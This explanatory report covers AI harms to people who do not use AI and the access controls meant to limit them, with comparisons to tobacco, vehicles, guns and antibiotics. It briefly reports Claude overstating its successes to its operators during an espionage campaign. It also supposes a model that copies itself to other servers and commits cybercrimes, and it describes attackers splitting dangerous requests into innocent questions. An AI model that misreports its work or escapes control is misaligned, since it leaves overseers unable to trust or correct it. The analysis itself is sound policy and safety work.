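# Harm from AI to people who do not use it, and controls on who may use high-risk AI capabilities

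## What is a third-party harm, and what is an access control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people who never used or bought them. For example, a swindler can clone a voice with AI and use it to trick someone out of money over the phone. Cars, guns, medicines and pesticides can also harm people who don't use them, and governments have written rules for each about who may have the product and on what terms, such as requiring a prescription, a licence or a check on the buyer. By 2026, AI companies and governments were running similar schemes for the AI capabilities they considered most dangerous.

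A third-party harm is harm to a person who is neither a user nor a customer of the product that causes it. An access control is any rule or mechanism that determines who may use a product or capability. Requiring drivers to have a licence is an access control, whereas requiring a speed limiter in every new car regulates the product itself.

### Users, customers and third parties

A user operates the product and a customer pays for it. Often they are the same person, but when a company buys a coding assistant for its engineers, the company is the customer and the engineers are the users. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) describe harm to a user in November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) imagines harm to a customer, a firm whose AI coding agent, supplied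 by another firm, introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. Anyone who relied on that platform but had no dealings with the agent's supplier is a third party, so one accident can harm both customers and third parties. The clearest example of a third party is a woman whose face a stranger puts into a sexual image with an AI image generator. She can be harmed without having an account with the company, and she may not know that it exists. Nearly all US states have passed laws against such images, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*.

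Much of the literature on AI incidents uses other terms. Allmendinger and colleagues call the organisation that provides or deploys a system an "AI actor", and anyone whom its use affects an "AI subject". The student is an AI subject, and so are the independent Turkish media outlets that lost 60–80% of their traffic, also in November 2024, when Google changed its search algorithms. A count of AI subjects therefore includes both users and outsiders. Under the European Union's AI Act, a person who uses an AI system privately is not a "deployer". The man who makes a sexual deepfake at home is a user of the image generator, but a rule that binds only providers and deployers does not apply to him.

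Some victims are hard to classify. A user's husband or daughter is a third party by the definition, but the user normally cares what happens to them and may choose a safer product for their sake. Employees of a deployer are also a hard case. A nurse who types into a hospital's AI system is a user, but a cleaner whose shifts the system sets neither uses it nor bought it. Still, the cleaner has a contract with the hospital and, if aware of the risk, can in principle ask for more pay or quit, which a passer-by cannot do. The hardest case is the fetus. A medicine that damages a fetus reaches it through the body of the patient who takes it, and the doctor who prescribes it can take account of both, but the child later born with the injury had no part in the choice. Legal systems differ on whether a fetus is a person before birth, and so on whether it can be called a "third party". It is probably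 best to treat third-party status as a matter of degree, depending on how much reason the person choosing the product has to care about the one who gets hurt.

### Externalities

In economics, a negative externality is a harm that an activity causes to people who took no part in the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, placing a purchase order. The order changes the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the goods matter for safety, the risk to workers. None of these people took part in the decision to authorise the agent to buy.

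The effects on that list differ in kind. When a rival loses a sale, somebody else gains roughly what the rival lost. Economists usually class such effects separately as "pecuniary" externalities, which work through prices and need not make society poorer. Extra danger to workers, by contrast, is a loss with no matching gain. The distinction matters for AI because some writers use "externality" broadly. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) start from costs to people who do not share in AI's gains, and they include the displacement of workers. An economist using a stricter definition would ask what society loses from displacement beyond a transfer from workers to firms and their customers. One answer that Faivre and Cen cite is that a firm laying people off ignores the fall in consumer demand that its layoffs cause for everyone else.

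A harm can also occur without an externality. Suppose a product costs *c* to supply and causes outsiders an expected harm *h*, for which the supplier or user pays *d* in compensation. The full cost to society is *c* + *h*, but the people who decide whether to make and use the product face only *c* + *d*. The externality is the difference, *h* − *d*. If compensation is complete, the externality is zero and economists say the supplier and user "internalise" the cost, although somebody has still been injured. If the victims get nothing, all of *h* is external. Compensation requires that someone can trace the harm to an actor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says this is particularly difficult once software acts for people, and that a good record of the agent's decisions could make it easier.

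### Product accidents and non-product accidents

Law and economics distinguishes product accidents, which harm a firm's customers, from non-product accidents, which harm strangers to the firm. Trout applies this distinction to AI. If a consumer follows a model's faulty advice and suffers minor harm, that is a product accident. Non-product accidents include a model reproducing a stranger's copyrighted work. A catastrophic example would be a model that copied itself to other servers during testing and committed major cybercrimes before anyone shut it down.

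Customers can respond to the risks they bear by changing what they buy and how much they will pay. Suppose a service costs $100 a year to supply, sells at cost, and causes expected accident losses of $50 per subscriber. A safeguard would add $10 to the price and cut those losses to $20. If subscribers bear the losses and know it, the service costs them $150 in total without the safeguard and $130 with it. They will choose the safer version despite its higher price, and a company that leaves the safeguard out will lose business. If the losses fall on strangers instead, subscribers will compare $100 with $110 and buy the cheaper version, even though its total cost to everyone is still $150, against $130 for the safer one.

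*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a pizza parlour, which loses customers if its pizzas poison the people who eat them, but probably not if its delivery vehicles hit pedestrians. It adds that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next one. That is weak evidence, since oil prices also affect revenue, but it fits the argument. Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical about liability to customers for many widely sold products, because markets and regulation already do much to make those products safe. They think the case for liability to strangers is stronger, because the firm does not lose sales when it harms them and because buyers will ignore strangers' injuries unless the price includes the cost of those injuries.

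The contrast is weaker in practice than in the example, because it depends on the subscriber knowing about the risk. Trout's review of the theory finds that firms' precautions tend to fall further below the efficient level when consumers can see less of a product's safety. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may find it hard to judge how often it errs, but at least has a reason to find out.

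### Misuse, malfunction and production

Trout deliberately limits the two terms to accidents, leaving out attacks and misuse. But people cause much of the third-party harm from AI intentionally, so harms need to be classified separately by cause and by victim.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions. Malicious use covers scams, fraud, blackmail, intimate images made without consent, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice, as well as the possibility of AI systems operating outside anyone's control. A hospital patient may be harmed by malicious use, if criminals use AI to break into the hospital's computers, or by a malfunction, if the hospital's own AI system gives a doctor bad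 advice.

Producing AI can also cause harm, before anyone uses it. Curl and Rozenshtein explicitly limit their map of AI harms to those from use, but Faivre and Cen discuss those from production. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and utilities have to build for the demand they expect. If a data centre then draws less than planned, the utility may, with its regulator's approval, recover the cost from other groups of customers, so a household's bill can rise even if it uses no more electricity. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

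An access control decides who may use something, which limits the harms it can prevent. It can prevent misuse directly if somebody can tell the likely wrongdoers from everyone else. It can also prevent harm from a malfunction when the user's skill matters, such as when a trained engineer would catch flawed code before running it. It cannot help when a model goes wrong in the developer's own tests, before there are any outside users to select. It also does not lower the household's electricity bill unless it reduces AI use overall. Ohio addressed such costs with a tariff that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whoever uses the AI that runs there.

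Some harms fit none of these causes. No searcher misused Google in the Turkish case, and a publisher can lose its readers even when a change to an algorithm works as its maker intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a further category, systemic risks, for effects of widespread use, such as those on the labour market. In these cases, millions of people each do something lawful and harmless, so an access control would have no particular wrongdoer to keep out.

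### Dual use

A dual-use capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that systems that write working code also help to create malware. Similarly, a system that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who repair them and attackers who exploit them.

In such cases the request itself often does not reveal the harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer has good reason to ask this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. The second person knows that an AI system would refuse an open request for help, but may answer a series of innocent-looking questions that add up to the same thing. A safeguard based only on the text has to treat both people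 alike, so it either refuses the vaccine designer or helps the attacker. Asking for an explanation in the chat does not help much, since the attacker can make one up.

Wybitul proposes requiring evidence that is hard to fake. The system would check a user's identity before giving out protocols for CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and would require a biosafety certificate before answering the question about viral proteins. Wybitul did not test this proposal, which assumes that knowing who somebody is tells you enough about what they want. A certificate shows that its holder has been trained to handle dangerous material, but a trained person can have bad intentions, and an amateur without a certificate may just be curious.

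### Five kinds of control

The table lists five ways societies control risky products. Product approval determines whether a product may be on the market at all, whoever the user is, so it is not strictly an access control. The table includes it because the other four usually apply to products that have already passed some form of approval.

| Control | Who decides | About what | When | Familiar example |
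|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product approval | A regulator | Whether anyone may market the product | Before the first sale | A new medicine |
| Prescriber gating | A licensed professional | Whether this user may have the product for this use | Before each supply or course of use | A prescription for an antibiotic |
| User licence | A licensing authority | Whether a person or organisation meets set conditions | Before first use, with power to revoke later | A driving licence |
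| Buyer check | The seller, or an authority the seller consults | Whether the buyer's identity or record is acceptable | At the point of sale or sign-up | A bank's "know your customer" check |
| Restriction to professional use | A regulator sets the rule and sellers apply it | Whether the buyer belongs to a trained occupation | Once for the product, then at each sale | A pesticide reserved for certified applicators |

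The four access controls differ mainly in what someone has to judge. A prescriber judges one use by one person, and the next medicine needs a new decision. A licensing authority judges the person but not each later use, so a licensed driver does not need permission for each trip. A seller who runs a buyer check may learn only the buyer's name and record. A restriction to professional use involves little judgment of the individual and relies on the training and discipline of the occupation. Real regimes combine these controls. For example, a certified pesticide applicator holds something very like a user licence, and a shop that asks to see the certificate is carrying out a buyer check.

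Each of these controls needs a gatekeeper, a party who can prevent misconduct by refusing to supply, authorise or assist. Pharmacists and banks are gatekeepers. So are the laboratories that print DNA to order, which have to screen orders because the same service can help research or a bioweapon. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) draws the parallel between these laboratories and AI. An AI company can be a gatekeeper as long as people reach its model through its own servers. It gives up that position when it releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters people can download and run without the developer's involvement.

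A developer also cannot get the same result by publishing a model and withholding some of the details. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose often offensive output worried the Microsoft researchers who built it. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This did not separate good uses from bad, because it blocked every use for people who could not replace the code and left the chatbot fully usable for anyone who found a substitute online.

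Shevlane's alternative is to let people use a model through a controlled interface that limits what they can do with it and prevents them from altering or copying it. This proposal gave access control in AI the name "structured access". An early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which approved users could use over the web but could not download.

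## How much harm has AI done to people who do not use it?

Nobody has a total for the harm that AI does to people who do not use it. The FBI counts fraud complaints that mention AI, researchers have estimated how many sexual images one chatbot posted in less than two weeks, and courts are hearing claims about two shootings. This evidence comes in different units, so it cannot be added up, and some of it is much stronger than the rest. Measured harm is harm that somebody has counted or estimated from a sample. Alleged harm rests on a claim that no court has decided, and projected harm is harm that a model or experiment suggests may come later.

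### Sexual images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

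The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated a higher number, about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which about 23,000 showed children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in that period, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised images of adults or children, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

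Both estimates are measurements. Chance in the sampling has little effect on the larger number, because with 20,000 images it would move the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could shift it by about a fifth either way. How the images were classified probably matters more than chance in the sampling. The newspaper's figure covers only women and a shorter period, which explains some of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million.

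Both numbers are estimates of images, not victims. One woman may appear in dozens of images, and some images may show invented people or users who wanted their own pictures edited. CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. But the estimates cover only images on X, not those people made privately in the separate Grok app. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the app reportedly continued to produce undressed images of real people, according to Engadget.

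### Fraud

The victims of AI-aided fraud are usually third parties, because the swindler is the one using the AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land. These made up about 2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

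These figures are measured from complaints, and the FBI says they may be too low. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor. A man who sends money to a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned, and many victims do not complain to the FBI. The figure could also be too high. A complaint might mention AI only because the swindler was selling shares in a nonexistent AI trading system. And where criminals did use AI, some victims would have lost their money to an ordinary scam anyway, so the harm that AI added is smaller than the total lost in frauds that involved it, though nobody knows by how much.

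In the best-known loss outside the United States, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in early 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. That amount equals almost 3% of all the AI-related losses in the FBI's report for 2025, so a few large thefts can change a national total substantially from one year to the next.

### Intrusions

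Some of the most detailed evidence on intrusions comes from AI companies, because they can see what people ask their models to do. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making decisions at a few points. It also found that Claude's reports to its operators overstated its successes, for instance by including login details that did not work.

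Anthropic measured these cases from its own logs, which outsiders cannot check. The counts cover only its own models and include only organisations, although the intruder also harmed the patients and citizens whose records were copied. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no log with any developer, so published cases probably over-represent attackers who used commercial services.

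### Violence by users

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Another 27 people were injured, two of them by gunfire. She had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned her months before the attack because it found her conversations alarming.

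O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI shut the account down but did not contact the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. CP24 (2026) reports that the company confirmed to the press that staff had considered a referral. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, about a dozen employees debated it, and the conversations had described scenarios of gun violence over several days.

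After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who do this, but it found the account only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, it would report the June 2025 account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to DW.

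The claim that a report would have prevented the shooting is still only an allegation. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the province filed a lawsuit in California in September 2026, asserting that a single phone call to the police could have been enough. The province also alleges that OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders overruled the team. O'Leary's letter does not mention such a recommendation.

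Police had answered several mental-health calls about the shooter, most recently in spring 2025, and at some point had seized guns from the home and later returned them to their owner. If OpenAI had warned them that June, they might have looked again at the guns, or they might have treated the warning as one more call about a troubled teenager. ChatGPT's contribution to the attack is also uncertain. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack. They allege that he discussed the preparations with her on Discord, a messaging service, from November 2025, and gave her advice and money.

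In the other case, a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University in April 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will not begin until June 2027 (Chaney, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, 2026). The evidence includes more than 200 AI messages (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised the accused on weapons and ammunition, and on when and where he would find the most people on campus (6abc, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was not responsible for the shooting.

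The two shootings have led to about 40 civil suits. Tumbler Ridge victims and witnesses have filed 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*), and the province has filed a 38th. OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A survivor of the Florida shooting sued in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*), and the widow of a man who died there has a separate case (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

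The number of suits is a poor guide to how often AI contributes to violence, because students and staff who witnessed the same attack filed thirty of them together. The deaths and injuries are established, but ChatGPT's contribution to them is an allegation that no court has yet decided.

### False statements, driverless cars and pollution

AI can harm people who do not use it by generating false statements about them. When a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the claim or publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $100 million from Google. It alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was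 suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Nobody has measured how common such errors are or how much harm they do, and people may never find out that AI has made false statements about them.

The evidence on driverless cars is much better, and most of it is favourable. Still, in October 2023 a driverless taxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked her into its path. Human drivers also injure pedestrians, so the useful figure is the difference between the two crash rates. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer in which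 anyone suffered a suspected serious injury or died.

If those figures are right, Waymo's cars have about eight crashes that injure pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. A rule that kept the cars off the road would then cause more injuries to people who do not use them than it prevented.

The result calls for some caution. Waymo's employees did the analysis, although operators of driverless cars have to report crashes to the federal regulator, so the company cannot simply leave out the bad ones. The human figures are harder to get right, because drivers do not report every minor crash to the police and the researchers had to adjust for that. Deaths are too rare for the comparison to show whether driverless cars cause fewer of them. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even human drivers might have had none over that distance.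 The result also applies only to one company's cars on the roads it has chosen. Because it is a rate per mile, total injuries will fall by less than the rate if cheap driverless taxis lead people to travel more.

Power plants and backup generators that supply data centres emit pollution that harms people living downwind. *The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 paper by Han and colleagues, estimated the public health cost of this pollution in the United States. They used forecasts of electricity demand to estimate emissions, then used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to convert these into illness, early deaths and dollars. Their highest estimate is more than $20 billion a year by about 2030.

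That is more than 20 times the AI-related fraud losses in the FBI's report, but the FBI's figure is the total that people said they had lost in 2025, whereas this one is a projection that assigns a monetary value to early deaths. The projection also covers all data centres, including those that store photographs or stream films, and it depends heavily on whether gas, coal or cleaner sources meet the extra demand for electricity.

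### Biological misuse

Governments and AI companies worry most that someone might use AI to help make a dangerous virus. There is no casualty count for this harm, and the evidence so far concerns how much help a model could give. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in a physical laboratory.

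The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safeguard classifiers (separate systems that block dangerous requests) turned off. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The tasks were modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main test was whether a participant could complete three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Laboratories commonly use this virus to carry genes, and it is not known to cause disease.

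Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference well within chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

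AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. These results fit a modest benefit best, but they are also compatible with no benefit. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main test.

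The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the steps as separate exercises without having to join them into one project. But participants could not study outside the sessions and had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. A determined person might get more out of the same systems. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

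The models are also out of date. One of them, Claude Opus 4, was already under stricter safeguards when the trial began, because Anthropic could not rule out that it would meaningfully help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. In the September 2026 system card for a much later model, Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's risk threshold for weapons of known types. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

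These classifications are a company's judgments about what a model could help someone do. Estimating the expected harm would also require knowing how many people would try, how many of them would fail for other reasons, and how many people an attack would kill. None of those numbers is known, so any figure for future deaths from AI-aided biology is based mostly on assumptions.

### Incident databases

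The AI Incident Database, the best-known database of AI incidents, does not show what share of victims were not users. It is a public collection built mainly from news reports that people submit. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Part of that rise may reflect more AI use or more press attention, so the count does not show whether the systems became more dangerous.

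Even if someone read every entry and marked whether the victim had used the system, the share of harm that fell on third parties would depend on whether they counted incidents or people. Suppose a database has one entry for the Gemini message that told a student to die and one for the Grok images. Half of the incidents harmed third parties, but nearly all of the people harmed were third parties, because the Gemini entry concerns one student and the Grok entry perhaps many thousands of women.

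Reporting is mostly voluntary, so the entries are also a skewed sample. Journalists will cover a school shooting, but not a small business that loses three customers because of a false search summary. Third parties, unlike users, may not know that an AI system was involved, so databases probably understate the harm to them. They could overstate it for spectacular crimes, however, because the victims are nearly always non-users.

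Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky a system is without a measure of how much the system is used, such as the number of conversations, images or miles driven. Among the systems described here, only driverless taxis have both kinds of data. Their operators have to report crashes and know how far their cars have driven, and the results can be compared with decades of records on human drivers. For chatbots and image generators, the companies hold the usage figures and nobody has a reliable count of the victims, so the share who were third parties is unknown.

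## How do these harms compare with those of medicines, cars, guns and other products?

For several older products, official records are good enough to show what share of the harm falls on third parties. This third-party share is *T* ÷ (*T* + *U*), where *T* is the harm a product does to third parties and *U* is the harm it does to users and customers.

The World Health Organization estimates in *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke. These figures put the third-party share of deaths at about 23%, but both are lower bounds, so the true share may differ by a few points.

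The share does not describe any one person's risk. Flor and colleagues estimated that 2.71 billion people, 767 million of them children, breathed second-hand smoke in 2023 and that it contributed to 1.66 million deaths, according to SHINE's *Paper provides up-to-date global, regional and national estimates of SHS exposure*. That is about 6 deaths a year for every 10,000 people who breathe it. The other 5.4 million or so deaths, spread over the world's 1.2 billion tobacco users, come to about 45 per 10,000. Very roughly, then, tobacco is seven times as dangerous to a user as to a bystander, but it has more than twice as many bystanders as users. (The two estimates of second-hand deaths agree because both rely on the Global Burden of Disease study, so neither confirms the other.)

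The share also ignores scale. A product that killed one outsider and no users would have a share of 100%.

### Medicines and antibiotics

For most medicines, third parties suffer only a small share of the harm, because a side effect normally injures the person who took the drug. The total harm is not well known, since about 90% of adverse drug reactions in Britain go unreported, according to *New rules?*, a study by Davies and Smakman (2024) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Undercounting patients' injuries makes the third-party share look too high, so better records would probably lower it further.

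Antibiotics, by contrast, can harm people who never took them, because bacteria that survive one person's treatment can infect someone else. The University of Oxford (2024) reports that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2019, when there was no social distancing to slow infections.

That number depends on what the researchers compared the resistant infections with. As CIDRAP's *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050* explains, they estimated deaths "attributable" to resistance by supposing that each patient had caught the same infection in a form that antibiotics could still treat. For deaths "associated" with resistance, they supposed that the patient had caught no infection at all. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024) forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths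 and 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050.

Not all of these victims are third parties. Some developed the resistant bacteria during their own earlier treatment, and some of the resistance comes from farms that give antibiotics to animals. The estimates do not separate these cases, so nobody can calculate what share were third parties. As an illustration, if half of the people who died in 2021 had caught bacteria that other patients' treatment made resistant, antibiotics would have killed about 570,000 third parties that year. This suggests why a product that is fairly safe for the patient can still be dangerous to others.

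### Road traffic

In the United States, 39,254 people died in traffic crashes in 2024, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Of these, 8,553 were outside any motor vehicle, including 7,080 pedestrians and 1,103 cyclists. Third parties therefore made up at least about 22% of the deaths, since this count leaves out people who died in a car because another driver ran into it.

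Fuller figures are available for crashes involving large trucks and those involving drunk drivers. The truck crashes killed 5,340 people, of whom 4,420 (83%) were not in the truck. Most of those were in other vehicles. In drink-driving crashes, the drunk driver is usually the one who dies. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports that 61% of the 11,904 people killed in 2024 were the impaired drivers themselves, 12% were their passengers, 16% were in other vehicles and 11% were outside any vehicle. Third parties made up 27% of the deaths, or 39% if the drunk drivers' passengers are included. The share is higher for trucks because their drivers sit high up in a very heavy vehicle, so the other person usually comes off worse in a collision. This makes the third-party share weak evidence of who was at fault.

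The share of harm that falls on non-users can also rise when a product gets safer for its buyers. People inside cars, trucks and buses made up 80% of US road deaths in 1996 and 62% in 2024, the lowest share in records going back to 1975. This is consistent with carmakers working harder to protect their customers than the people their customers hit. However, a rise in motorcycling would have a similar effect, because the other 38% includes motorcyclists.

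Worldwide, 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025. More than half were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and nearly a third were motorcyclists, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). At least a sixth were therefore walking or cycling.

### Firearms

Guns killed 44,447 people in the United States in 2024. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* classifies 27,593 of the deaths (62%) as suicides and 15,364 (35%) as homicides. The rest were police shootings, accidents and unexplained deaths. The third-party share is about 35%, because a homicide victim, even one who owns a gun, is a third party to the gun that fired the shot. Counting injuries as well as deaths would raise the share, because people often survive being shot by someone else but seldom survive shooting themselves.

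The share of gun deaths that are homicides varies widely from place to place. The District of Columbia had 18.0 gun homicides and 1.5 gun suicides per 100,000 people in 2024, so over 90% of its gun deaths were homicides. In Wyoming, suicides accounted for 19.7 of the 23.4 gun deaths per 100,000, which leaves at most 16% for homicides. The share also changes over time. Between 2021 and 2024, gun homicides fell by 27% nationally while suicides rose slightly, and homicides went from 44% to 36% of the two combined. The guns were much the same. The share of harm that falls on third parties therefore depends partly on who uses a product, not only on the technology.

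### Pesticides, reactors and aircraft

Most deaths from pesticides are suicides. Mew and colleagues (2017) estimated that at least 110,000 people a year killed themselves with pesticides between 2010 and 2014. Pesticides harm outsiders mostly by making them ill when spray or gas drifts off a field. Lee and colleagues (2011) found 2,945 people in 11 US states who fell ill from drift between 1998 and 2006. About 47% of them were at work, many on nearby farms, and 92% had only mild symptoms. Outsiders therefore make up a tiny share of the deaths but a larger share of the illnesses. Farmworkers who did not spray the pesticide are hard to classify as users or outsiders, as is the hospital cleaner whose shifts an AI system sets.

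Nuclear power harms very few people outside its plants in a normal year, so any estimate of the share of its harm that falls on third parties depends on rare accidents. The explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. WHO projected in 2006 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people, a group that included both clean-up workers and residents. No one can check this projection by counting deaths, because a few thousand extra cancers would be too few to detect among the far larger number that such a population would have anyway.

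Airliners are normally dangerous mainly to the people on board, but a deliberate attack can reverse that. When an Air India jet crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, it killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground, so third parties made up 7% of the deaths. On 11 September 2001, hijackers killed 2,977 people, of whom about 2,730 (92%) were in or near the buildings the planes hit.

### AI beside the other sectors

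The table compares these sectors with four kinds of AI harm. It also includes banking, which writers on AI regulation often use as a comparison. "Traceable" means that somebody could normally connect an injury to the person or company responsible. This is not always possible even on the roads. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* reports that drivers who fled the scene hit 24% of the pedestrians killed in traffic in the United States in 2024. The entries without numbers are judgments.

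| Sector | Third-party share | Consent of those at risk | Intent | Traceable to a source? | Does the harm spread? | Worst case | Can a physical item be withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | About 23% of deaths | Smokers partly, bystanders rarely | None | Seldom, for one death | No | No single large event | Yes |
| Most medicines | Low | Patient agrees | Accident | Often | No | Thousands of patients | Yes |
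| Antibiotics | Unknown, probably high | None from later victims | None | Almost never | Yes, between people | Untreatable epidemic | Yes |
| Road vehicles | At least 22% of US deaths | Drivers yes, pedestrians hardly | Mostly accident | Usually | No | Dozens per crash | Yes |
| Firearms | About 35% of US deaths | None from homicide victims | Deliberate | Often | No | Dozens per attack | Yes |
| Pesticides | Low for deaths, higher for illness | Neighbours none, farmworkers little | Self-harm or accident | Often, for drift | Drifts, but does not multiply | Thousands, from a factory leak | Yes |
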